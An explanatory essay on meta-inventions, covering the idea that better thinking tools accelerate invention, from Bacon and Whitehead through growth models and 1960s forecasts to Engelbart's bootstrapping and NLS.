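# Meta-invention: the idea that better thinking tools speed up all other invention

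## What a meta-invention is and what is claimed for it

A meta-invention is an invention that raises the rate at which people make other inventions. Writing, algebra, the scientific method and the computer are common candidates. Proponents argue that better thinking tools (anything that lets people or machines reason, remember, calculate or communicate better) speed up invention, and that some of the new inventions are themselves better thinking tools, so progress speeds up further progress. Between about 1960 and 2001, several mathematicians, engineers and writers used this argument to forecast ever faster change. The argument has become practically relevant again now that AI companies use AI systems for part of their own research.

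Comparing a better plough with a better notation for calculation shows how an ordinary invention differs from a meta-invention. The plough turns more soil in a day, so a farmer who buys one harvests more. The farmer gets the same gain every year, but the next improvement to the plough is about as hard to find as before.

Suppose a Roman clerk has to multiply XLVII by XXXVI. He can record both numbers in Roman numerals, but he can't easily multiply with the numerals themselves, so he moves counters on a board and writes down the result. In the Indian numerals that Europeans call Arabic, a digit's value depends on its place, so 47 × 36 splits into 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, which add up to 1,692. Anyone who knows the multiplication table up to nine can do this on paper, and a second person can check the intermediate steps. Astronomers, surveyors and engine builders all calculate, so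 this notation lets each of them try out more ideas in a week than before.

Meta-inventions differ from other inventions in degree. A plough that lets fewer people feed a village leaves some people free to tinker, which speeds up invention a little. A notation also has everyday uses, such as writing correct bills. An invention counts as a meta-invention when its effect on the work of inventing is large and fairly direct.

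### The idea and its names

The idea is older than the label and has no single author. Francis Bacon, in *Aphorism Concerning the Interpretation of Nature*, a part of his *Novum Organum* of 1620, observed that people had discovered gunpowder, silk and the magnet by accident. He expected orderly search to produce, in a modern English version of his text, "far better things, and more of them, and at shorter intervals". He also described how experiments lead to causes and general principles, which lead to new experiments. But Bacon was claiming less than endless acceleration, because he expected this process to finish. He wrote that if someone could supply the facts, people would not need many years to discover all causes and complete every science.

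Three centuries later, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead declared Bacon's prophecy fulfilled in *The Nineteenth Century*, a chapter of *Science and the Modern World* (1925). He wrote that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". He ranked writing above the steam-engine as an invention, but was struck by the difference in pace. People took something like a thousand years to develop writing and about a hundred to develop the steam-engine, and by the nineteenth century they had come to expect further advances.

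Whitehead held that a scientific idea is not yet an invention, because a long period of design lies between the idea and the product. He used "method" to mean the disciplined attack on one difficulty after another by which people in the nineteenth century learned to do this design work. He gave the Germans most of the credit, since their technical schools and universities trained professionals and no longer had to wait for the occasional genius.

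Later writers reused Whitehead's phrase. The economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn in nearly the same words in 1957, and a year later the media theorist Marshall McLuhan applied the phrase to the arts, in a passage reprinted in *McLuhan on Whitehead*. MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing Invention* (2004) applied it to research universities, inventors such as Edison and the big industrial laboratories, and asked whether a new method of invention was coming.

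Others reached the same idea by sorting inventions into kinds. In 1999 Edge's *What Is the Most Important Invention in the Past Two Thousand Years?* gathered more than a hundred answers from scientists and writers, several of whom chose the scientific method or the number system rather than a gadget. In his reply, the linguist George Lakoff divided inventions into gadgets such as the printing press, particular mental inventions such as Arabic numbers, and general mental inventions such as the scientific method and democracy.

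The political scientist Charles Murray devotes a chapter of *Human Accomplishment* (2003) to "meta-inventions". He introduces the term as his own, though he may not have been the first to use it. Murray defines a meta-invention as a new "cognitive tool" that meets four conditions. It must be an idea rather than a thing. Some societies must have created it while others did not, which rules out spoken language. It must let people do a whole class of new things, and a transformation in practice and achievement must follow. Writing is his model case. He proposes fourteen more for the period after 800 BC, but warns that their borders are fuzzy and the exact number is arguable. The list includes logic, the mathematical proof, Arabic numerals, the calibration of uncertainty (probability theory), the scientific method, linear perspective, polyphony and the novel.

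None of Murray's four conditions concerns the rate of invention, so his list is a poor fit for the argument that progress speeds itself up. Polyphony transformed music, but it is hard to see how it would have led to an earlier steam engine. Murray's conditions exclude the printing press because it is a physical device, and they would exclude the computer for the same reason. Yet Bacon had already singled out printing for its usefulness in spreading knowledge, and spreading knowledge faster is a very plausible way to speed up invention.

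In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the word "meta-innovations" for innovations that change how fast other innovations accumulate. His *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) defines the term more fully as innovation in the processes by which people try new things and spread the better versions. An earlier paper, *Towards "meta-innovation" in Brazil* (Etzkowitz, de Mello and Almeida, 2005), used the word in a different sense, for the ways business incubators connect university research with local needs.

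Hanson counts only four meta-innovations large enough to show up in world growth: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. He suspects that all four were better ways to spread innovations rather than to create them, though he is unsure of this for farming and least sure for industry. He leaves out writing and electronic computing because growth did not speed up when they arrived, but he allows that they may have helped make later speedups possible. If he is right, the best-known thinking tools were not enough on their own to speed up world growth, which weakens the case for expecting that the next one will be.

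### Three claims in one argument

That some inventions help people to invent is hardly in dispute. Progress that feeds on itself requires more, namely that three claims hold together:

1. A thinking tool raises the inventive output of the people who use it.
2. The gain spreads across many fields.
3. Part of the extra output consists of better thinking tools.

Murray's history contains good evidence for the claim about output, and some against it. Mathematical proof is the clearest success. Mathematicians can use one proved result to prove another, and after enough steps they reach truths that no gifted improviser could have seen directly. But musical notation apparently did not radically change music in ancient Greece or China. The Chinese mathematician Zhu Shijie had a forerunner of Pascal's triangle, a table for counting the ways an event can happen, some 350 years before Pascal, but Murray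 notes that nobody in China followed it up. Logic seems to have harmed the sciences for a time. Murray writes that its prestige overrode observation for centuries, and that the two together produced the scientific revolution only after scholars restored the balance. So a society benefits from a thinking tool only if people take it up, and they may need a second tool before the first one helps.

Probability theory is an example of how a gain in one field can spread to others. In 1494 Luca Pacioli asked how two gamblers should divide the stakes if their game ends early. The first to win six rounds takes the stakes, and one player has won five rounds while the other has won three. The trailing player can win only by taking three even-chance rounds in a row, which happens one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), so the leader should get seven eighths of the money. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked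 out how to solve such problems in their letters of the 1650s. Murray traces the same reasoning from gambling to statistics, the management of economic risk and quantum theory.

That is a very wide spread, but quantum theory came more than two centuries after the letters. Breadth matters to the argument because fields depend on one another. Engine designers with a new tool will soon want better metals, and if the tool doesn't help metallurgists, the designers will have to wait for them.

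Arabic numerals also illustrate the claim that better tools lead to still better tools. Murray credits the mathematician al-Khwarizmi, writing in about 810, with both a full description of the numerals and the work that gave algebra its name, and he treats algebra as the first sign of what the numerals would do for mathematics. If he is right, one new thinking tool helped to produce another within decades. The inference is a little quick, since the two could have appeared together without one causing the other, but this is the right kind of case to look for.

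The writer Kevin Kelly makes the general claim that better thinking tools speed up all other invention. He writes in *Speculations on the Change of Change* that the basic structure of language has stopped evolving, while the scientific method continues to evolve very rapidly. His *Evolving the Scientific Method* calls science the most potent invention because it includes a method for reinventing itself. But a method can keep changing for a long time without yielding more per researcher, so revising their methods does not necessarily make scientists faster.

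### Faster progress and accelerating progress

Even if a tool speeds up invention, invention won't necessarily keep getting faster, as an example with small numbers shows.

Suppose a society has 100 inventions and adds 10 more each year. After ten years, someone devises a notation that permanently doubles the rate to 20 a year. If the notation does not help anyone find a further tool, the rate stays at 20. A graph of total inventions would become steeper once and then continue in a straight line.

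In Whitehead's history, the method of invention was in place by the late nineteenth century, yet he called the last twenty years of that century one of the dullest stages of thought since the First Crusade. He was judging the quality of ideas, not the number of inventions. Systematic research kept every branch of science advancing, even rapidly, but mostly within existing ideas. Hanson describes a similar pattern on a far larger scale. In his account, economies grow by a constant percentage until a meta-innovation raises that percentage in one jump. Growth then stays at the new rate until the next jump, which may be thousands of years away.

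Invention keeps accelerating only if new tools keep arriving, and the pattern of acceleration depends on the time between them. The table below varies only when the tools arrive. In each case the society starts as before, with 100 inventions and 10 new ones a year, and each new tool doubles the rate.

| When a new tool appears | Years before each doubling of the rate | Growth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
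| Once, after the first 100 new inventions | 10, then no more | One jump, then steady |
| Each time the total stock doubles | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Exponential |
| After every 100 new inventions | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Super-exponential |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In the middle row, the society needs more new inventions for each tool (100, then 200, then 400), but it also makes them faster. The two effects cancel, so every doubling takes ten years. This growth becomes enormous if it lasts, but its rate is finite on any given date.

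Super-exponential growth is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the last row, the next tool takes 100 new inventions however many the society has already made, so the wait halves each time. The eleventh tool would follow the tenth in less than four days.

Those shrinking waits add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, a sum that approaches 20 but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the first twenty years, and at year 20 the rate has no finite value. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the equation, and it usually means that the equation no longer describes what it was meant to describe. The table leaves out the time people would need, long before year 20, to build prototypes and wait for experiments to finish.

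Growth can also slow down while the tools keep coming. Suppose each tool doubles the rate of invention but takes four times as many new inventions as the last. The rate keeps rising, but the wait for each tool doubles, from 10 years to 20 and then 40. So even a society that never stops improving its thinking tools may see no explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", a run of machines that each design a more intelligent successor, requires the designers to improve at least as fast as the next design gets harder.

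## Knowledge that feeds its own growth, and the first forecasts built on it

Good's intelligence explosion needs designers who keep getting cleverer. According to an older theory, invention speeds up even if nobody gets cleverer, because every invention becomes material for later ones. A person with the brain of a Stone Age hunter can build a lathe if others have supplied the steel, gears and motor. In this theory, a plough adds to the material just as a notation does, so thinking tools have no special role. They become important once people have more material than they can sort through.

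### Acceleration with unchanged minds

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the speedup in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, using coal as his gauge of progress. By his figures, world coal output had doubled roughly every ten years from 1840 to 1900, and by the end of that period engines were getting three to four times more power out of each ton. Adams checked the rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

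This growth is exponential. Adams wanted a super-exponential law, and he partly assumed the acceleration it required. He had no such series for the eighteenth century, so he assumed a doubling every 25 or 50 years, remarking that the period mattered little until one accepted the acceleration itself.

For the long run, Adams proposed a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. A force of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256, so it doubles once in the first century, twice in the second and four times in the third. This growth is super-exponential, but the force remains finite at every date. The formula also depends on the unit of measurement, since a force measured as 1 would stay at 1 forever. Adams acknowledged that any other formula would do as well.

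Adams also estimated that the number of people "engaged in pursuing force" had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and that they had instruments that amounted to new senses. He doubted that the ordinary mind could keep up, and wrote that another generation at this pace would require "a new social mind". He expected every American of the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied coal output about a thousandfold by then, but it grew less than tenfold.

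The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that material culture grows because people mostly keep their old techniques when they add new ones, and the more techniques they have, the more they can make out of them. In his view, better brains could not explain this enormous growth, because human biology had barely changed since the last ice age. Even a gifted person in the ice age could not have invented the streetcar, because the parts did not exist.

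Ogburn's best evidence was a list, compiled with Dorothy Thomas, of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If invention depended on a rare genius, such coincidences should be unusual. The length of the list suggests that once the necessary parts are available, somebody will put them together. The list is weaker evidence that invention speeds up, because inventions could depend on earlier ones in this way even if each new one took as long as the last.

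Hornell Hart, another American sociologist, looked for the acceleration by plotting long series, such as speed records and the range of weapons, between the 1930s and the 1950s. A single technique usually followed an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep climb and a levelling off. A newer technique often took over before the old one had flattened, and the later climbs tended to be steeper, so the combined curve bent upwards. However, people try very hard to improve speed and weapons, and a series for the productivity of teachers might have shown much less acceleration.

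The historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted scientists and journals, and reported in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling every ten to fifteen years depending on what one counts. If the total number of people who have ever worked as scientists doubles every 15 years, it grows eightfold over a 45-year working life. Seven in eight of all scientists up to that point therefore began work within those 45 years.

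Recruitment explains these figures equally well, though they are often used to show that knowledge speeds up its own growth. If scientists and papers both double every 15 years, each scientist publishes as much as before and all the growth comes from adding scientists. Price also estimated that the number of outstanding scientists grows only as the square root of the total, so a country that wants twice as many outstanding scientists must train four times as many scientists overall. He pointed out that if the trend continued for about another century, there would be more scientists than people. He expected growth to slow and level off in an S-curve, and thought the slowdown had already begun.

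### Pairs of ideas and the capacity to test them

Simple arithmetic illustrates Ogburn's mechanism. If each invention joins two existing elements, then n elements form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten elements form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the number of elements slightly more than quadruples the number of pairs. A pair that works becomes a new element. Once people had the light bulb, they could combine it with a stand to make a desk lamp or with a car to make headlights.

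The table below follows a society that starts with 100 ideas. In every round, its inventors test untried pairs of ideas, and one pair in a hundred works (fractions are rounded down). In the second and third columns they can test every untried pair, while in the last column they have the staff to test only 20,000 a round.

| Round | Ideas, no limit on testing | Untried pairs, no limit on testing | Ideas, at most 20,000 tests a round |
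|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 149 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 209 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 316 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 516 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 716 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 916 |

Growth without the limit looks unremarkable for a few rounds and then explodes. Under the limit, the society gains 200 ideas in every round from the fourth onwards, while its backlog of untried pairs keeps growing.

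The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this idea in "Recombinant Growth" (1998). One of his examples is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials before he found a filament that worked in his bulb. Every trial uses money and labour. At first a society has so few ideas that it can test every promising pair of ideas, and the supply of ideas limits growth. Later there are more pairs than it can test, and growth depends on its capacity to process them. If it always spends the same share of its income on this work, that capacity grows along with income, and growth settles to a steady exponential rate.

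Weitzman's result depends on how the cost of successfully combining ideas changes over time. Growth can stop if that cost keeps rising, and the model can produce infinite growth if it keeps falling.

Here thinking tools matter more than other inventions. Suppose the inventors in the last column get a method of calculation that lets them check a pair in half the time. They can now test 40,000 pairs a round and find 400 new ideas instead of 200. Another hundred ordinary ideas would not have helped them, since they already have more pairs than they can test. But the rate rises only once unless some of the new ideas improve testing further.

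Later economists disagreed about how well people can sort through the combinations. Charles Jones (2021) assumed that better combinations quickly get rarer. If their quality follows a bell curve, an inventor has to examine about six on average to beat a current best one standard deviation above the mean, and more than three million to beat one five standard deviations above it. In Jones's model, the explosive growth in the number of combinations makes up for this, and progress stays exponential. But he also assumed that researchers need resources only to develop the promising combinations, not to find them.

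Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl (2018) doubted that anyone can keep doing this. If inventors can combine any number of ideas at once, 266 ideas give about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. In their model, AI can speed up discovery by helping researchers find and combine knowledge. They argued that even a very capable AI would eventually face more combinations than it could search.

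### Extending a curve or modelling its causes

Professional forecasters in the 1960s needed dates, which the number of possible pairs doesn't provide. Ralph Lenz, an engineer who worked for the US Air Force, got his dates by trend extrapolation, extending a measured curve into the future. In *Technological Forecasting* (1962) he plotted measures of performance such as the top speed of aircraft. Transport planes tended to reach the speeds of military planes some years later, so he also used military speeds to forecast transport speeds.

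Lenz's method does not require a theory of why the curve rises, but it implicitly assumes that new thinking tools will keep arriving and will help as much as past ones did. If slide rules and wind tunnels helped engineers make faster planes, the curve's past slope already includes their effect. A forecaster who extends the curve and then adds extra growth for computers may be counting the same kind of help twice.

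Raymond Isenson and Lawton Hartman tried to model the causes of the growth of knowledge. They calculated that growth from the number of scientists, the output of each scientist and the communication between them. Communication can make total output grow faster than the number of scientists. As a simplified example, suppose 100 scientists each produce one result a year on their own, and every pair exchanges ideas and so produces another hundredth of a result. There are 4,950 pairs, so the group produces 149.5 results a year. Two hundred scientists form 19,900 pairs and produce 399 results. Doubling the number of scientists therefore multiplies their output by about 2.7, with no change in individual ability.

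But nobody can keep in touch with 199 colleagues. If each scientist can follow only 50 others, 100 scientists produce 125 results and 200 produce 250, so doubling the number of scientists only doubles the output. This is Weitzman's shift again, with attention as the scarce resource. A tool that let each of the 200 follow 100 colleagues would raise their output from 250 to 300.

A forecaster can therefore represent a thinking tool in such a model as higher output per scientist or better communication, and calculate how much faster knowledge would grow. Lenz's curves don't allow this. However, someone has to estimate the tool's effect, and output per scientist is much harder to measure than the speed of a plane. To get a feedback loop, the modeller must also let new knowledge raise scientists' output or improve their communication. If both stay fixed, knowledge speeds up only as fast as universities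 train more people.

### The RAND survey and the enhanced brain

Forecasters could also ask experts. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes a survey they ran for RAND, an American research organisation that worked largely for the military. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels covered subjects such as science, automation and weapons, and each went through four rounds about two months apart. Between rounds, the experts received a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons behind them, and could then revise their own answers. This procedure, called the Delphi technique, was meant to spare experts the pressure of a face-to-face meeting.

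Gordon and Helmer assumed that innovation was accelerating. In their first question to the science panel, they wrote that the pace of innovation had been rising steadily while the delay between an invention and its use had been shrinking. They concluded that many generations of inventions could come into use within the 50 years the study covered.

The experts took machines and drugs for raising intelligence seriously. The table gives the median date for three of these forecasts and the range containing the middle half of the answers.

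| Development | Panel | Median date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 |
| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990 to never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 2600 | 1997 to never |

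The science panel also expected drugs that lastingly raise intelligence, with a median date between 2000 and 2020.

Gordon and Helmer asked experts to date each development separately, and did not ask how any of these devices might speed up the others. For example, no expert had to estimate how much sooner people might control gravity, which was also on the list, if physicists could connect their brains to computers. Some may have allowed for this privately, but the published medians don't show it.

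The method could have handled such a question. The weapons panel gave dates for both business as usual and a crash programme, which it expected to cut the wait at least in half for more than half the weapons. The experts therefore estimated the effect of more effort on invention, but nobody asked them about the effect of more intelligence.

Gordon and Helmer came closest to describing the feedback loop when they listed possible military uses for the developments the panels had forecast. They listed a "possible edge in scientific and technological innovation" for the recording of information on the brain, which had a median date of 2600. For the brain-computer link, which the experts expected about six centuries earlier, they mentioned space combat and tactical decisions.

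The science panel also considered eight possible changes to the practice of research. It strongly agreed that four of them were both desirable and likely. These four included automated information retrieval, but not the use of computers as "colleagues" or the artificial stimulation of inventiveness. Gordon and Helmer wrote in their sketch of 1984 that automated libraries would greatly aid research.

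Leaving out the brain devices made little difference to forecasts for the years before 2000, since the experts expected most of these devices later. Leaving out the high-IQ machine is harder to justify, because such a machine in 1990 could have affected every later item on the list, unless it could do little besides score well on tests. The science panel may have expected a machine that limited, since it agreed early on that computing machines would not become the most significant source of intelligence on earth within 50 years, if ever.

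Bauman reviewed the survey for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* and found some accurate forecasts, but counted the population forecast among the clear misses. The experts had expected about 8 billion people by 2100, and the world reached that number about 80 years early.

### Kahn and Wiener's year 2000

Forecasting had become fashionable by 1967. That year, in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the sociologist Daniel Bell complained that no reliable method of prediction existed, even for technology. He did expect a new "intellectual technology", the use of computers for simulation, mathematical modelling and other aids to decisions. But he thought that, in its gadgets, the United States of 2000 would be more like that of 1967 than different from it. He expected the computer to change intellectual life and organisations more than people's daily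 lives, and he did not infer that it would speed up everything else.

The best-known forecast of that year was *The Year 2000* by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded. The book lists 100 technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century, followed by 25 less likely ones. The main list includes chemical methods for improving memory and learning, and electronic communication with the brain. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on the less likely list, along with connecting brains directly to computers to increase mental capacity.

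Such expectations were common at the time. Time's *The Futurists* described chemical and electrical treatment of the brain as the most exciting prospect in medicine, and to some people the most frightening. Gastil, Karlik and colleagues included a paper on drugs to improve memory and learning in their background studies on education policy for the US Office of Education.

Kahn and Wiener expected the pace of change to keep increasing, but they treated this as one long-term trend among several. They also noted that if computers kept improving tenfold every two or three years until 2000, people would have to rethink all current ideas about the limits of computers. They did not apply this idea to their other forecasts. For example, a successful link between brain and computer in 1980 would presumably have brought forward many of the hundred innovations on their list, but they gave no alternative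 list for that case.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each of the hundred innovations on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one. An average of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. Cheap high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

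Whether 45% is a poor score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred their confidence from what they wrote. They had called the 25 less likely innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%. They considered the hundred more likely, so each should have had a probability above 83%. They also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims that these innovations had a great likelihood of arriving by 2000. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

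He cautioned that many of the forecasts are vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so there is nothing to compare the score with. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser found this hard to reconcile with much of the text.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to steady trends in the underlying technologies and described a "positive innovation loop", in which cheaper components lower the cost of innovating, which lets more people learn and contribute, and their contributions keep the trend going.

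This is a version of the feedback loop that doesn't require better brains, but it seems to have worked mainly within computing. If better computers had strongly sped up all other invention by 2000, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for medicine, materials and transport should have benefited too, but most of them failed. The comparison is rough because some of those forecasts may have been hopeless from the start. No computer would have made human hibernation practical by 2000, for example. Even so, computers had been in use for half a century by then, and their benefits had spread much less evenly across fields than the argument for general acceleration requires.

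## Tools that extend human thought

Intelligence amplification means raising what a human mind can do by joining it to tools. Some researchers wanted to do this with filing systems, screens and ordinary computers. They assumed that people would keep choosing the problems and judging the answers while the tools improved. They hoped to help thinkers long before brains could be linked directly to computers, which the median expert on RAND's automation panel did not expect before 2010.

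In "As We May Think" (1945), Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, wrote that scientists were publishing far more than their colleagues could find or read. He gave the example of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which went unnoticed for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people who could have built on it. Bush proposed an early thinking tool called the memex, a desk that would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm. A reader could join any items into a named trail and give a copy of the trail to a colleague. Nobody built one, but it was meant to ease a problem that Weitzman later modeled, in which people have more ideas than they can sort through.

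In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated problem-solving as selecting the right answer from many possible ones, and argued that a machine could amplify this power of selection. A person who checks one answer a second needs up to twelve days without sleep to search a million possibilities, while a machine that checks a thousand a second needs about 17 minutes. The machine adds to the person's power of selection much as a crane adds to its driver's strength. But someone still has to specify how the machine will recognise a right answer, which is easy for a combination lock and very hard for a theory of heredity.

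In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours to find out how much of his work a machine could take over. He reported in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. For example, he once compared six studies of how well people understand speech through noise, each of which had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours calculating comparable figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

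Licklider's figure implies that computers could make his work much faster, but only up to a limit. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, he could do 100 hours' work in 15, nearly seven times as fast. If it only halved the preparation time, the same work would take 57.5 hours, about 1.7 times as fast. He knew that one person was a poor sample. He also counted drawing graphs as preparation, though people sometimes get an idea while they draw.

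### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out a much more detailed plan. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) wrote that people had jokingly suggested he was looking for Ashby's "intelligence amplifier". He rejected the term at first because he did not hope to make anyone's brain more intelligent. He later accepted it because he reasoned that a person with well-organised tools can act more intelligently than the person alone.

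Engelbart called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Artifacts are physical objects, such as pencils and computers. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for them. Methodology covers the procedures people use to reach a goal, and training gives them the skill to use all three. Someone from a society without cars has the same senses and muscles as a city driver, but can't drive through traffic without the rest of the system.

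A change in one part of the system tends to change the others. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart imagines a typewriter with a pen-shaped scanner. The writer runs the scanner along a line of old typing, and the machine types it again. At first this only saves retyping. But a writer who can easily rearrange old drafts can write the first draft in any order and sort it afterwards, which is a new method. Keeping files of notes for use in several pieces of work then becomes practical too. The writer may want better labels for those files, which is a change in language, and has to learn to use all of these things.

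Engelbart described such changes as spreading up and down a hierarchy of skills. A better way of copying text improves the higher skill of planning an argument, and the new way of planning may use some simple skill that had no value before. He therefore wanted researchers to redesign the system as a whole. He expected that if they left the job to the market, equipment would arrive slowly and people would change their habits a little at a time.

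Engelbart thought intellectual effectiveness could improve as much as personal travel had since the days of horses and sailing boats. In *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"* (2018), the programmer Kragen Javier Sitaker estimates that travel speed rose nearly fortyfold, from roughly 8 metres a second by horse to 300 by jet airliner.

### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart suspected that the tools people use for handling symbols affect their language and their ability to think. A shepherd who can count his 27 sheep needs to remember only one number instead of what each sheep looks like. Pencil and paper then let people store and arrange symbols outside their heads. Engelbart expected the computer to bring the next stage, in which a machine rearranges the symbols on command.

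Douglas Engelbart could not easily test a tool that did not exist yet, so he made an existing one worse. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and used it to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization". The sentence took 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 42 seconds with the brick, and the writer had to use large letters to hurry with the brick. Writing the sentence twice this way tired an untrained hand and arm.

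Engelbart asked how civilisation would have developed if every pencil had been as clumsy as one tied to a brick. He thought that governments and merchants would have kept different records, fewer people would have attempted long calculations, and writing systems would have used fewer strokes. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) quotes his later explanation that people's bodies and tools only happen to let them write as fast as they do.

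The times measure handwriting rather than thought, though. If writing is a tenth of the work of making an argument, a pencil that takes 2.1 times as long to write with makes the whole job only 11% longer. Engelbart could reply that the drudgery would make people give up on long arguments altogether. This is plausible, but timing people as they write one short sentence with a brick tied to the pencil can't show it.

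### Bootstrapping and the ABC model

Engelbart recommended building the new tools for computer programmers first. Programmers can solve large problems alone, and there is a clear test of their solutions, which is whether the program works. The research would also need a lot of programming, so any tool that helped programmers would speed up work on the next one. Engelbart wrote that his researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong".

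He later named this strategy bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Similarly, when a computer starts up, a small permanent program loads a larger one, which loads the rest.

In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2002) explained the strategy by separating three kinds of work. A is an organisation's ordinary work, B is improving A, and C is improving B. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* gives building mousetraps as an example of A work, and adds that most organisations already do some C work, but weakly and haphazardly.

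Imagine a factory that makes 100 mousetraps a day:

1. The workers assemble the traps. This is A.
2. A small group finds a quicker way to fit the spring, which raises output by 5%. This is B. The project takes the group a year, and they spend half of it repeating tests that earlier groups had already run.
3. Somebody notices the waste and sets up a shared, searchable record of past tests. This is C. The next B project takes six months.
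4. The people doing C keep their own findings in the same record, so they find the next improvement to B sooner. This is bootstrapping.

The table follows four versions of the factory for five years. Every finished B project raises output by 5%.

| What the factory does | B projects finished in each year | Traps a day after five years |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 128 |
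| A and B, with one C improvement after a year | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 155 |
| A and B, with a C improvement every year that doubles the pace of B | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 454 |

A single C improvement speeds up growth only once, as does a new notation that leads to no further tools. To keep growth accelerating as in the bottom row, the B group would have to finish a project about every three weeks by the fifth year, and it would soon run out of faults to fix in a mousetrap factory.

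Engelbart accepted that returns on B eventually fall, and offered C as the way to raise them. He did not explain how C would avoid the same problem. In the example, the searchable record removes the largest source of waste, so the next C improvement will probably save less time.

He also argued that organisations should share their C work. A mousetrap firm and a library do different things at level A, but both can use a better way of recording what they have learned. His example was the quality movement in industry, in which even competing firms developed standards together and shared what they knew. If all organisations share their C work, they all improve faster, but none gets far ahead of the others.

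### What the laboratory built and what became of it

Engelbart put the plan into practice at SRI in the 1960s. His team built NLS, the oN-Line System, which combined the mouse, windows, linked documents and tools for working in groups. The team had its own computer. Each workstation had a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a handset with five keys that the user pressed in combinations.

In the laboratory, the NLS researchers did use their tools to build better ones. They wrote their plans, programs and reports in NLS, and Engelbart recalled that they needed hyperlinks to keep track of their work, more than two decades before the web. They also built a compiler-compiler, a program that helps people write compilers, which translate programming languages into instructions a machine can run. They used it to create special languages, then programmed NLS in them.

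It is much less clear how much the team's earlier tools sped up the building of later ones. In his 1962 report, Engelbart wanted to let groups of four to six people improve their own programming rather than start with carefully controlled experiments. He assumed that any worthwhile gain would be obvious, and that if it wasn't after a year or so, the work could become more scientific. So there is no good measurement of whether the team built its tenth tool any faster than its first, whereas researchers have since measured the direct gains from AI assistants in trials.

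In December 1968 Engelbart gave a ninety-minute live demonstration of NLS to about a thousand professionals at a computer conference in San Francisco. Charles Irby, an engineer who went without knowing what to expect, recalled in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* that he was "completely blown away". He later joined Engelbart's laboratory.

Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. In *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, his daughter, Christina Engelbart, blames competing ideas about computing, including personal computers, office automation and artificial intelligence. She also claims that his laboratory probably produced more innovations than any other computer laboratory, and credits bootstrapping. She may be right about how much the team produced, but a talented team with generous funding and a new kind of machine might have invented a great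 deal without bootstrapping.

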